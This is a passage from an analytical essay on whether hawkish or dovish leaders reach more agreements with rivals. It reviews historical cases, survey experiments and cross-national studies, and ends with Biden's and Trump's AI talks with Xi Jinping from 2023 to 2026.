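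Carter negotiated in secret and announced the result in December 1978. Senator Barry Goldwater sued him over the defence treaty and lost. Congress then passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which committed the United States to supplying Taiwan with defensive arms and gave the island stronger assurances than Carter had proposed. Carter, a dove, completed the rapprochement but had to accept some of his critics' terms, which broadly fits the modest version of the saying.

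This refutes the claim that only a hawk can reach an agreement with a rival, at least for agreements on diplomatic relations. It could still be true that a hawk must go first, after which anyone can follow. Schultz's model gives some support to that idea, since hawks in it are better placed to start cooperation. But Carter may have been able to follow Nixon for another reason. Coyer, in a thesis on Congress and China policy from 1969 to 1980, argues that rapprochement would have been impossible without major changes in how Congress viewed the Cold War. Those changes would have helped presidents of either party.

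### Obama and Iran

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to restrict its uranium enrichment, reduce its stockpile and admit inspectors in return for sanctions relief. Obama was labeled a dove before the deal. While running for president in 2007, he said he would meet Iran's leaders without preconditions, and his rivals called him naive.

No Republican in Congress supported the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. But Obama had not submitted it as a treaty, and under a law passed that spring Congress could block it only by passing a resolution of disapproval, which he could veto. He needed just over a third of either chamber to sustain a veto. In the Senate, 42 Democrats blocked a final vote on the resolution. As a treaty, the agreement would have fallen about 25 votes short of the required two-thirds majority in the Senate.

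A dove can thus obtain substantial limits on a rival without persuading any hawks, which counts against the claim that only a hawk can reach agreements. The case is only partly comparable to arms control between great powers, because Iran accepted the restrictions while the United States gave up sanctions, not weapons. Congress might have been harder to bypass if the agreement had cut American forces.

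Bypassing the Senate also made Obama's agreement with Iran less durable. Trump left it in May 2018 without a vote in Congress, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Senate approval would not necessarily have saved it, since Republican presidents have abandoned ratified treaties too. Trump promised a better deal but had not obtained one when he left office in January 2021, so of the two presidents, only Obama, the more dovish, had reached an agreement on this issue.

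### Trump and Kim Jong Un

Trump's meetings with the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un partly resemble Nixon's trip to Beijing. In 2017 Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", and in June 2018 he became the first sitting American president to meet its leader. Republicans who had mocked Obama for offering to talk to dictators mostly supported Trump, and he suspended large military exercises with South Korea with little political damage at home. This fits the idea that hawks can sell diplomacy more easily, but party loyalty would also explain it. Trump was also less clearly a hawk than his threats suggest, because he had said during the 2016 campaign that he would be willing to speak to Kim.

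The summits produced no arms limits. In Singapore, Kim promised only to work towards the "complete denuclearization" of the Korean Peninsula, without a timetable or inspections. In Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to dismantle the nuclear complex at Yongbyon in exchange for relief from the main United Nations sanctions, but Trump refused. They met once more at the Korean border that June, and North Korea went on building weapons.

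The two leaders failed to agree on terms, so Trump had nothing to submit to Congress, and approval at home was never the obstacle. The case does not contradict the claim that hawks face less opposition at home when they make agreements, but it counts against the claim that they reach more of them.

Goldfien's theory would also predict this outcome. In 2017 Kim had tested long-range missiles and what his government called a hydrogen bomb, so he would count as a hawk based on evidence from before the summits. A president with unusual freedom to make a deal was negotiating with an autocrat who didn't want one on terms Washington would accept.

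## Survey experiments: how voters react when a hawk or a dove offers peace

Trump's meetings with Kim produced no agreement for Americans to judge. Carter and Reagan did reach agreements with the Soviet Union, but they differed in party as well as reputation, and they faced different Soviet leaders. Survey experiments remove such differences by using a fictional president. Researchers write versions of a short scenario that differ in one feature, such as the president's reputation, randomly assign each respondent to read one, and ask whether they approve of what the president did. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average, so any difference in approval beyond sampling error must come from the feature that varied.

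Experiments also avoid the selection problem in historical comparisons. Doves who expect opposition at home may offer peace only when the offer is sure to be popular, so the historical record can understate how much support they would lose by making an offer. In an experiment, the researcher decides what the president does and can measure how voters react to offers that a real president would have avoided.

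### The price of a peaceful gesture

*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) directly tested the saying that only Nixon could go to China. Respondents read about a president with a hawkish or dovish reputation who either made a conciliatory gesture to an adversary or left policy as it was.

Gestures were unpopular whoever made them. According to Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research, disapproval of a dove was 35 percentage points higher after a gesture than after no change in policy. Disapproval of a hawk was 12 points higher, which gives the hawk a 23-point advantage.

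That 23-point figure is the difference between two increases in disapproval, not between two final ratings. Suppose, with invented starting points, that 30 percent of respondents disapprove of a hawk who leaves policy alone and 20 percent disapprove of a dove who does. Gestures would raise disapproval to 42 percent for the hawk and 55 percent for the dove, a gap of 13 points. The increase is still the right measure for a president deciding whether to make an offer, because it shows how much disapproval the offer itself would add.

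The hawk in this experiment also lost support, though less than the dove did. That conflicts with Nincic's politics of opposites, which would lead us to expect voters to reward a hawk who turns conciliatory. A hawk who cared only about approval would have kept the existing policy. The result therefore supports the claim that hawks lose less support at home than doves do, but gives no reason to expect hawks to seek agreements more often. An arms treaty might be more popular than these gestures because it binds both sides at once, whereas a president who makes a gesture moves first and hopes for a response.

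Mattes and Weeks found support for two explanations of the hawk's advantage. Respondents had more confidence in conciliation when a hawk pursued it, as voters do in Cukierman and Tommasi's referendum model. They were also more likely to see a hawk who made a gesture as a moderate. This fits Schultz's argument that an offer eases voters' fear that a hawk would never cooperate with anyone. Both explanations can be true, but confidence in the policy helps an agreement win approval, while an image of moderation helps the president win re-election and may do little for the agreement.

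The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the advantage itself, because researchers can randomly assign a president's reputation but not a respondent's confidence in the policy. Someone who approves of the president for another reason may report confidence in the policy to be consistent.

The hawk's advantage persisted after respondents learned how the adversary had reacted, whether the gesture had succeeded or failed. After a failure, the advantage may owe more to the hawk's image as a moderate than to confidence in the policy. If voters trusted a hawk's offer only because they took it as a sign that peace was safe, the extra trust should fade after a rebuff, which suggests that the hawk misjudged the adversary. The hawk's image as a moderate can survive a rebuff more easily, because the hawk did at least try.

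Failed conciliation itself seems to lower public approval of a government. Davies and Johns (2016), in *The domestic consequences of international over-cooperation*, asked members of the British public to judge their government's handling of a new nuclear power that seemed to threaten Britain. They compared hawkish policies with inducements, which are rewards offered in return for better behaviour. Successful policies were generally more popular than failures, but respondents were more forgiving of failed hawkish policies than of failed inducements. Davies and Johns think this helps explain why governments avoid inducements.

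If Americans react in the same way, a hawk is better off than a dove after a failed offer, but either might have been better off if they had tried pressure and failed. The safest policy at home could then be one that never produces an agreement, which would make leaders less willing to seek one.

### Separating reputation from party

Survey respondents may infer a president's party from his or her hawkishness, or the reverse. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, varied the president's party. They ran one experiment with 10,400 people in late 2006 and another with 2,500 in October 2008. In their scenario, a foreign government masses troops on the border of a smaller neighbour. The president, a Democrat or a Republican, might stay out or promise to defend the neighbour. After a promise, the president might win a concession, back down, or fight a successful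 or unsuccessful war in which over 4,000 Americans die.

Trager and Vavreck expected voters to be kinder to presidents who acted against type, meaning Republicans who stayed out and Democrats who fought. The table shows the share of respondents in the 2008 experiment who disapproved of the president's handling of the crisis.

| Outcome | All: Republican president | All: Democratic president | Independents: Republican president | Independents: Democratic president |
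|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed out | 46% | 48% | 23% | 65% |
| Lost the war | 53% | 34% | 63% | 37% |
| Won the war | 31% | 23% | 28% | 19% |

Among all respondents, the president's party made no significant difference to approval when the president stayed out. Trager and Vavreck attribute this to party loyalty. Of the Democrats they surveyed, 56 percent approved of a Democratic president who stayed out, but only 17 percent approved of a Republican who did the same.

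Independents, who have no party loyalty to sway them, reacted as the saying predicts. Their disapproval of a president who stayed out was 42 points higher when he was a Democrat. Only 47 independents read the version in which he stayed out, though. If half of them read about each party, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 16 to 68 points, so its direction is fairly secure but its size is uncertain. The corresponding gap in approval, 43 percent against 29, was not statistically significant.

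The same logic applies in reverse to war. A Democratic president who fought and lost had an approval rating of 47 percent, against 37 percent for one who stayed out. Trager and Vavreck conclude that Democratic presidents can have an incentive to fight wars they will not win. In Cukierman and Tommasi's model, voters also believe a dove who proposes confrontation. If voters doubt doves who make peace but believe those who fight, public opinion discourages dovish presidents from making the agreements they want.

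Respondents in 2008 may have been thinking of George W. Bush, an unpopular Republican who was fighting two wars. To check, Trager and Vavreck ran another experiment with 664 students after that year's election. The president was always a Democrat, and only the president's reputation as a hawk or a dove varied. The results closely matched those for party. A hawkish reputation can therefore produce the pattern without a Republican label, which suggests that a hawkish Democrat could have much of the same advantage, although a sample of non-students would give stronger evidence.

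Staying out of a war also differs from reaching an agreement with a rival. In this scenario, the larger country conquers its neighbour, so some respondents may have disapproved because the president abandoned a victim, not because they doubted that peace was safe.

Approval depended heavily on what the president had said earlier. In the 2006 experiment, 40 percent approved of a president who had said from the start that the United States would stay out. Approval was 25 percent if the president stayed out after saying that the country would not tolerate an invasion, and 16 percent if the president had specifically promised military protection. Trager and Vavreck found no sign that party changed this penalty for backing down.

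Hawks who make peace often have to go back on something they have said. If voters punish this as they punish a leader who breaks a promise to defend a country, a hawk who has only sounded tough has more room for an agreement than one who has publicly ruled out a particular concession. The penalty for a treaty may be smaller, though, because voters probably object less to a softer position on arms control than to a broken promise of defense.

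### What an endorsement is worth to voters

Trager and Vavreck also varied whether the opposition party in Congress supported or criticised the president, which gives some idea of how voters respond to endorsers. In the 2006 experiment, Republican support raised approval by 9 points for a Democratic president who stayed out, while Democratic support raised it by only 2 points for a Republican who did the same. Support from the more hawkish party seems to reassure voters about a decision they might otherwise put down to dovishness.

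The smaller 2008 experiment gave a similar result for Democratic presidents. When a Democratic president stayed out, 43 percent of respondents approved if congressional Republicans supported the decision and 33 percent if they criticised it. For Republican presidents the effect seemed to reverse, with 27 percent approving when Democrats supported the decision and 41 percent when Democrats criticised it. Trager and Vavreck warn that the sample was too small to establish the shift for each party separately. They did not find this reversal in the larger experiment, so there is little reason to think that praise from doves damages a hawk.

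These results suggest that an endorser can win over the public as well as other senators. That would make the endorsement more valuable to a dovish president, and might let the endorser demand more in return.

### How well voters know who is a hawk

Mattes and Weeks told respondents the president's reputation. Real voters must infer it, and party is the easiest cue to find. Kertzer, Brooks and Brooks (2021), in *Do Partisan Types Stop at the Water's Edge?*, doubt that party tells voters much. They ran two national survey experiments on what Americans think a typical Democrat or Republican wants in foreign policy. The stereotypes varied by issue and were generally weaker and less distinct in foreign policy than in domestic policy.

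Kertzer, Brooks and Brooks found that Americans' stereotypes of the two parties closely matched the actual preferences of each party's supporters. Voters who see little difference between the parties on an issue may therefore be right.

If voters don't strongly associate Republicans with opposing some form of cooperation, a Republican president who proposes it isn't acting against type, and voters learn little from the proposal. The weak stereotypes may also help explain why party mattered so little among all respondents when Trager and Vavreck's president stayed out. The parties may not yet have settled reputations on a new subject such as AI limits, in which case the president's personal record would matter more than the party label.

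Voters could also use gender as a cue. Those who expect women to be less warlike might treat a woman who offers peace as a dove, whatever her record, and penalize her more than they would a hawk. A woman who anticipated this might avoid making offers or try harder to look tough. But gender is a crude guide to a leader's beliefs, and a well-known hawkish record could override the stereotype.

The words "hawk" and "dove" themselves affect how people answer surveys. In March 2026, YouGov asked 1,107 American adults about their own views on military force, with and without the labels (*Hawk-Dove Experiment*, 2026). Without the labels, 45 percent mostly or completely identified with the view that force should be used rarely, but only 38 percent identified as doves to the same degree. The share identifying with frequent use of force rose from 14 to 20 percent when YouGov added the word "hawk".

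These differences are not much larger than the survey's sampling error, but they suggest that some people with dovish views dislike the word "dove." An experiment that calls a president a dove may partly measure a reaction to the word, so it is safer to describe what the president believes instead.

### How the offer looks from abroad

An agreement also needs a willing rival. In April and May 2021, the same two political scientists who had measured the hawk's advantage at home ran two experiments on how people respond to a foreign leader's offer. They asked 4,575 Americans to imagine that in 2027 a Russian president closes military bases in the Arctic and says he hopes to find common ground. Respondents read that he had a reputation for preferring either military solutions or diplomacy, then said whether the United States should close some of its own bases in return.

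The two experiments differed in which country was stronger in the Arctic. In one, the United States had nine bases and Russia had seven. When Russia closed one, about 30 percent of respondents wanted to reciprocate if a hawk made the gesture, and support was 16 points higher if a dove did. When the numbers of bases were reversed, only about 17 percent wanted to reciprocate a hawk's gesture, and support was less than 3 points higher for a dove's, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

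In both experiments, respondents were 31 points more likely to believe that a dovish Russian leader wanted peace than that a hawkish one did. So the reputation that reassures people in a hawk's own country makes people in the rival country wonder whether the offer is a trick.

The researchers expected a larger sacrifice to make a hawk more believable, but found no clear sign of this. The dove led by 12 points when Russia closed five of its seven bases and by 16 when it closed one, which was not a significant difference. When Russia started with nine bases and closed seven, total support for reciprocating rose from 18 to 44 percent, and the dove led by 6 points. In that case, the terms mattered far more than the leader's reputation, because the closures left the United States in the stronger position.

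In real governments, groups decide how to respond, which may make a bad reputation even harder to overcome. Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues (2025), in *Diplomacy by Committee*, had people assess an adversary's resolve alone or in groups. Groups initially judged the adversary to be more resolved than individuals did, and changed their minds less after receiving new information. Resolve is different from sincerity, but a cabinet that has already formed a view of a foreign hawk might be equally slow to change it.

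The 2021 figures show how a hawk's disadvantage abroad could cancel an advantage at home. In the experiment where the United States was stronger, 46 percent of respondents would reciprocate a dove's gesture and 30 percent a hawk's. If these shares are treated as the chance that a rival accepts, a dove's offer is about one and a half times as likely to succeed abroad. A hawk who made as many offers as a dove would then have to be about one and a half times as likely to win approval at home to reach the same number of agreements. This is only an illustration, because public support is not the same as a government's decision.

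The experiments asked Americans about an unelected foreign leader, so they don't show whether Beijing would prefer an American dove. Goldfien expects foreigners to prefer doves when the leader is unelected and hawks when the leader is elected. A fair test would ask Chinese officials or citizens about a hawkish and a dovish American president. The researchers expected people in other countries, including non-democracies, to be similarly suspicious of hawks, but they didn't test this.

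*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports an experiment run in both China and the United States. The security dilemma arises when each side takes measures for its own defence without realising how threatening they look to the other. The experiment found signs of this thinking in both publics, especially among Chinese respondents. Asking people to consider the other side's perspective often made them favour escalation. An American hawk's offer might therefore meet considerable suspicion in China, though these results concern the two countries rather than the reputations of particular presidents.

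### From a questionnaire to a treaty

Respondents learn an invented president's reputation from a sentence or two and know little else about the president, with no scandals or economic record to consider, so reputation may weigh more heavily than it would with a real president. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues examined this by repeating and extending earlier survey experiments in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023). Presenting a situation as hypothetical made no substantive difference to the results, but adding more detail about the context weakened the effects. The 23-point advantage is therefore probably larger than a hawk could expect in practice.

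Respondents also answer before anyone has campaigned against the policy. Carter's opponents had six months to attack SALT II between its signing and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In that much time, voters hear from many people besides the president. *Armies and Influence* (Jost and Kertzer 2024) found that when cabinet advisers disagree, Americans defer heavily to those with military credentials, even on non-military issues. A general's testimony might therefore build more support for a treaty than the president's reputation does.

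None of these experiments includes a Senate, and respondents who disapprove of one decision may still vote for the president. Senators might still react to a leader's reputation much as voters do. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on political elites and on the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences. But senators can also gain from defeating the president, and those who have read classified assessments of the rival have less need to rely on the president's reputation.

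Presidents act on what they believe the public wants, so even an accurate measure of public opinion doesn't show what they will do. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compares surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. Nixon similarly misjudged public opinion on China in 1971. A dove who overestimates the penalty for making an offer may never make one, and a hawk may claim credit for taking what was only a small risk.

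No published experiment appears to have varied which president proposes AI limits, and there appears to be no direct replication from 2025 or 2026 of Mattes and Weeks's domestic experiment. A study of AI limits would be straightforward to design. Researchers could show respondents the same agreement with China and randomly assign the president's party and reputation, each independently of the other. They could also vary how easily inspectors would catch a violation, to test the formal models' implication that the hawk's advantage is largest when violations are hard to detect.

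## Statistical studies across countries: who offers cooperation and who obtains it

Surveys can measure disapproval of an invented president, but not whether a real leader loses office. Statistical studies follow real leaders across many countries and decades, and record who lost power, who started crises and who ended wars. They cover far more cases than the 15 arms treaties and, unlike Goldfien's two case histories, include failures. But the leaders' reputations were not assigned at random, and the leaders chose when to make an offer.

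### Why success rates mislead

Because leaders choose when to seek an agreement, a high success rate may reflect caution rather than skill. In an invented example, a hawk wins approval for 18 of 20 attempted agreements and a dove for 40 of 80. The hawk seems much better at selling agreements, but the two could be equally persuasive. If any leader would have succeeded on 18 of the 20 easiest occasions and 22 of the next 60, a hawk who tried only the easiest 20 and a dove who tried all 80 would get these same results.

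Comparing leaders who faced similar rivals reduces this problem, but researchers can adjust only for conditions they can measure. A leader's private sense that a rival is ready to deal is very hard to measure, and it may determine whether a cautious hawk seeks an agreement.

Doves also seem to choose carefully when to approach rivals. James Kim's 2024 article in *Presidential Studies Quarterly* examined how American presidents' hawkishness and popularity relate to the normalisation of diplomatic relations. According to Goldfien's summary, doves may pursue diplomacy with rivals when they are comfortably ahead in the polls, because they expect to lose support by doing so. This supports the suspicion that the historical record understates how much support doves lose by making peace offers.

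Anyone studying Kim's subject can also learn only so much from it, because only 14 people have been president since the Second World War ended and a few unusual ones could create or hide a pattern. Diplomacy also partly determines popularity, so it is hard to tell which came first unless the polls clearly predate the decision.

### Who loses office

Data on many countries show the risk that these doves seem to anticipate. In *When Doves Cry*, Colaresi (2004) used data from 1950 to 1990 to compare leaders who offered a rival cooperation and got none in return with leaders who took a harder line. He used event history analysis, which estimates how a condition changes the chance of an event, here the loss of office, in a given period. He found strong evidence that leaders whose offers went unanswered were more likely to lose office, and concluded that leaders can have a domestic incentive to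 keep a rivalry going.

Colaresi defines a dove as a leader who offers unreciprocated cooperation, so a lifelong hawk who makes one offer and gets nothing back counts as a dove. His result therefore measures the political damage from a failed offer, and can't show whether a hawkish reputation reduces it. Mattes and Weeks found in their experiment that hawks kept their advantage even when the rival rebuffed them. Testing this on real leaders would require dividing the leaders in Colaresi's study whose offers failed according to what they believed before they made them.

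His result has another possible explanation. A rival that ignores an offer is probably more hostile than one that accepts, and voters who feel threatened might have replaced the leader anyway.

*The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation Differ for Hawks and Doves*, by the political scientist Jeff Carter, gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. Carter studied leaders between 1919 and 2001 and defined hawkishness as a general willingness to use military force, so his labels don't depend on whether a leader made an offer. He estimated the effects of political survival and crisis initiation on each other together, because fear of losing power can affect whether a leader starts a crisis, and a crisis can affect whether the leader keeps power.

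Doves were more likely than hawks to lose power when conditions such as an international rival or an unsettled territorial dispute made their country likely to start a crisis. New leaders also tended to be more hawkish than the ones they replaced under those conditions. When a crisis was unlikely, doves were no more likely than hawks to lose power.

Some of the penalty that Colaresi attributes to failed offers could therefore come from being dovish in dangerous times. The two studies define doves differently, so it is uncertain how far their findings overlap, but Jeff Carter's result doesn't depend on a dove having offered anything.

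His finding is also a reason to distrust raw counts of agreements, because countries with dangerous rivals seem to end up with more hawkish leaders.

### Leaving a war

Leaders who withdraw from a military intervention without achieving their main political objective also give something up, though not by treaty. Koch and Sullivan (2010), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go Now?*, studied when this happened in 47 interventions that the United States, Britain and France began between 1960 and 2000, each involving at least 500 regular troops.

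Koch and Sullivan used party as a proxy for hawkishness, counting Republican presidents, Conservative prime ministers and Gaullist French presidents as right-wing. They supported this choice with surveys in which right-wing voters were more willing to continue military operations, but they said the pattern depends on the period, since the parties' positions have changed over time.

They expected leaders to worry most about their own supporters, particularly when their general popularity was low. Right-wing supporters are more likely to punish a leader who gives up on a war, while left-wing supporters would rather accept a worse outcome than endure a long war. Falling approval should therefore make right-wing leaders keep fighting and left-wing leaders withdraw.

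Koch and Sullivan found that when approval dropped by about 10 points, the risk of withdrawal in a given month fell by 52 percent under right-wing leaders and became thirteen times higher under left-wing ones. The risk was about equal for both when approval was between 45 and 55 percent. Above 55 percent, right-wing leaders were more likely to withdraw.

The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. Only 15 interventions ended in withdrawal, fewer than the 19 explanatory variables in the model behind the headline estimates. A simpler model, with only party, approval and the interaction between them, implies that a 10-point drop in approval reduces the risk of withdrawal by about 36 percent for the right and raises it by about 80 percent for the left. The difference between the parties is still clear, but the effects are much smaller than the thirteenfold estimate.

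Koch and Sullivan also re-estimated the simpler model 14 times, each time leaving out a different failed intervention, and the results held. When they analysed each country separately, the effects kept the same direction but were no longer statistically significant.

Koch and Sullivan discuss two leaders from the Iraq war, which began after their data end. George W. Bush's approval fell from about 70 percent after the invasion to below 40 percent by December 2005, yet in January 2007 he announced that he would send 21,500 more troops. This fits the theory well. Tony Blair, a left-wing prime minister, kept British troops in Iraq with approval in the 30s. Koch and Sullivan argue that he is not a counterexample, because his approval was already in the low 30s before the war and had stopped falling.

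A secure hawk may then be more likely to compromise than a struggling one who needs the party's most loyal supporters. Nixon's approval was 53 percent just before he left for Beijing, in the range where party made little difference to withdrawals, so one couldn't have predicted from this result that he was especially likely to compromise.

But leaving a war is a poor proxy for reaching an agreement. A government can withdraw without persuading the other side of anything, and some of the opponents in these interventions were rebel groups rather than states. An unpopular left-wing leader who brings troops home also ends a burden that supporters already resent, while signing an arms treaty creates a new risk.

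In the timing results, withdrawal also became more likely after the party that sent the troops had lost the executive to another party. Koch and Sullivan suggest that a new government may find it easier to abandon a failing war it didn't start, though voters may also have changed the government because the war was failing. If the first explanation is right, some leaders can reverse course, whatever their own reputation, because the earlier policy was someone else's, but this would not help a hawk who had personally opposed peace for years.

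### What a rival gives a dove

Doves may be better at getting a rival to respond because, as Clare argues, an adversary will concede more to a dove whom hawks might otherwise replace. Colaresi's and Jeff Carter's results on who loses office suggest that doves do risk being replaced.

Yet Colaresi's cases also show the limits of this incentive. All of his doves made offers that their rivals left unanswered. Some rivals may not have understood what would follow, or may have cared more about the issue in dispute than about who would govern on the other side. Others may have expected the dove to lose office anyway, so a concession would have gained them very little.

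Clare's argument concerns a dove whose opponents are hawkish and have a real chance of taking power. Under it, a dove with a dovish opposition has no leverage, because the adversary would be content with either in office. More leverage also doesn't necessarily mean more agreements. A dove might use it to get better terms for an agreement that would have happened anyway, though better terms should make the agreement easier to sell at home.

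### Selling and seeking

Goldfien describes a trade-off between a hawk's credibility and a dove's motivation, but the experiments measure only credibility. Mattes and Weeks had a hawk and a dove make the same gesture, so their experiment isolates how well each can sell it. Real leaders first decide whether to make a gesture at all. Hawks can therefore lose less support for a given offer while doves make most of the offers.

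In the earlier example, a hawk wins approval 90 percent of the time and a dove 50 percent of the time. If that difference really is due to persuasion, and rivals accept offers from both equally often, the dove has to make 1.8 times as many offers to end up with the same number of approved agreements. If rivals are one and a half times as likely to accept a dove's offer, which is roughly what Americans' answers about Russian bases suggested when the United States was stronger, the dove has to make only 1.2 times as many.

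Time in office has the opposite effect. If doves with a dangerous rival last two-thirds as long as hawks, they would have to seek agreements at 1.8 times the hawks' yearly rate to catch up. These numbers are invented, except for the one taken from the experiment, but they show that a moderate difference in willingness to seek agreements could cancel a large advantage in selling them, and that losing office early could cancel much of what doves gain abroad.

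The evidence that doves seek agreements more often than hawks is mostly indirect. Jeff Carter found that hawks are more likely than doves to start crises, so we might expect them to make fewer peace offers. But a leader could start a crisis and later negotiate, as Sadat did, or do neither. Kim's result, as Goldfien reports it, suggests that doves hold back when they are less popular, which would narrow the difference between doves and hawks. The claim that doves make more offers is plausible and follows almost directly from the meaning of "dove", but none of these studies includes a count of offers by leaders whose beliefs researchers had classified beforehand.

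### Findings that still conflict

The studies disagree about how popularity affects leaders. On Goldfien's account of Kim, doves need popularity before they risk diplomacy. Koch and Sullivan found that left-wing leaders became more willing to end an intervention as they lost popularity. The findings could differ because a dove who opens talks has to worry about the wider public, while a left-wing leader in an unpopular war has to worry about the party's own voters. An arms agreement could involve both groups, and these results don't show which would matter more.

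Koch and Sullivan found that popular right-wing leaders were the most willing to give up on a military objective, but Jeff Carter found that the difference between hawks and doves in starting crises was largest when leaders were politically secure. Political security may let hawks do what they think best, whether that means ending a war or starting a confrontation. If so, security makes hawks harder to predict but does not make them reliable peacemakers.

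Clare expects a rival to prefer dealing with a dove, while Goldfien expects it to prefer a hawk if the leader is elected. Both could be right about different stages. A rival might offer the most to a dove who could soon lose an election, but put the most effort into talks with a hawk who is secure in office. Comparing the offers rivals make to the same elected leader early in a term and just before an election would help settle this.

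Reputation also leaves much of a leader's support at home unexplained. Han (2026), in *The International Landscape of Peace*, compares two South Korean presidents, Roh Moo-hyun and Moon Jae-in. They came from the same liberal party, voters widely regarded both as doves, and both held summits with North Korea. Around the time of Roh's summit in 2007, 10.9 percent of South Koreans approved of his North Korea policy and 47.8 percent disapproved. In 2018, 64.4 percent supported Moon's policy, and in a Gallup survey half the supporters of the conservative Liberty Korea Party backed his initiative.

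Han thinks events involving other countries explain part of the difference. In his survey experiment, Americans who watched news of conflict between Japan and China became less supportive of cooperation with China. His analysis of more than a million tweets also found that South Korean hostility to the North rose when tensions rose between Washington and Pyongyang. Twitter users don't represent the whole public, and we can't tell from two presidents how much a hawk would have gained in either year. But Moon's support among conservatives is evidence against the idea that a dove must always struggle to win over political opponents.

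Mattes and Weeks, in their 2024 review of research on how rivals make peace, leave open whether hawks or doves are "ultimately more likely to achieve peace" (quoted in Goldfien). Existing datasets list from several dozen to more than a hundred rivalries, which should be enough for the full count Goldfien recommends if researchers can classify the leaders.

*Making Up Is Hard To Do* comes with a dataset built to test whether shared democracy and trade speed up reconciliation. It has 1,342 yearly observations of 60 pairs of countries that fought each other between 1945 and 2010. Researchers could add each leader's earlier beliefs, but the dataset would still leave out rivals that never went to war with each other.

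Cross-country studies would also have to separate the effect of a leader's beliefs from the effect of the leader's supporters. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018) argues that rivalries end when the coalition behind a leader changes, because some groups gain from a rivalry and others lose from it. When a dove replaces a hawk, the coalition usually changes as well, so a study that recorded only the leader's beliefs would attribute the effects of both changes to those beliefs. Comparing countries where a hawk narrowly won an election with countries where a dove narrowly won could help, since their electorates would be similar, but few close elections have been held during a serious rivalry.

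## Biden's and Trump's AI talks with Xi, 2023–2026

Recent diplomacy over AI provides a rough version of the comparison that close elections would allow. Between November 2023 and November 2026, Joe Biden, a Democrat, and then Donald Trump, a Republican, discussed AI with the same Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Much else changed in those three years, including what AI systems could do, but the two records show what Xi would agree to with each president and how people in Washington reacted.

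### Biden: Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a "modest deliverable" and noted that the two governments described it differently. The American official summary referred to the risks of advanced AI systems, while the Chinese one was vaguer and listed AI alongside subjects such as counter-narcotics. Beijing still publicised the talks the next morning, through its state news agency's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (Xinhua, 2023).

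American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

Biden got more from his last meeting with Xi, in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently. In a briefing published by The American Presidency Project, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made the statement on nuclear weapons before. Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point.

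The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the United States to keeping humans in charge of nuclear decisions, but Xi's government had not said this before, according to WUTC (2024). Biden therefore obtained a new commitment from Beijing without giving anything up. The statement is a declaration rather than an AI limit, because it binds neither government and includes no way to check compliance.

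Clare's argument that an adversary concedes more to a dove to keep hawks out of office can't explain Xi's decision. Trump had won the presidential election eleven days earlier, so a concession could no longer help Biden's party. Xi may have wanted a point of agreement in place before Trump took office, or he may have thought the statement required little of him.

Biden's AI diplomacy met some distrust at home. After Woodside, The Washington Times (2023) reported critics' warnings that China's communist government couldn't be trusted. Because that objection is about China, it would apply to any president's agreement. It gives doves a credibility gap only if people worry more about China's trustworthiness when a dove is negotiating.

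No prominent member of Congress appears to have campaigned against the Lima statement. The principle already had some Republican support. In April 2023, Republican congressman Ken Buck had joined three Democrats in proposing a bill to stop AI systems from launching nuclear weapons without human control. Biden also needed no vote and had only two months left in office, so opponents had little to gain from a fight. A Democrat could therefore make this declaration without much trouble, but its quiet reception is weak evidence of how an agreement requiring real US concessions would have fared.

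### Trump in Beijing and Washington

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments again committed to talks on AI, which was roughly the point Biden had reached in 2023. The Cipher Brief's *Part II*, a commentary on the summit, describes the planned talks as the first "intergovernmental dialogue" on the subject, although officials had held one in Geneva two years earlier.

Xi seemed to be in no hurry. ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap*, a podcast discussion of the visit, describes the American proposal for a dialogue on AI safety as Washington's only real leverage at an otherwise empty summit. It also suggests that Xi was holding back concessions until September, when Trump would most want a success before the midterm elections. If so, the timing of the elections gave Xi leverage.

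In September Xi visited Washington for three days. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In the Chinese account of the talks, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

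The incident channel went beyond anything Biden had announced. It could help if, for instance, an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other and each government needed to know whether the attack was deliberate. But it doesn't limit what either country can build.

Trump made it clear that he did not want to go further. On 24 September he said that he and Xi were content to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Hindustan Times, 2026). Two days later he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He explained that America led China by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up".

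These remarks concern a president's willingness to accept limits rather than his ability to sell them. A president who believes his country is well ahead has a reason to refuse a limit that would let the other side catch up. Limits also need some form of inspection, which a president who wants to keep American work closed to China would find hard to accept.

### Shenzhen and the "joint guardrails"

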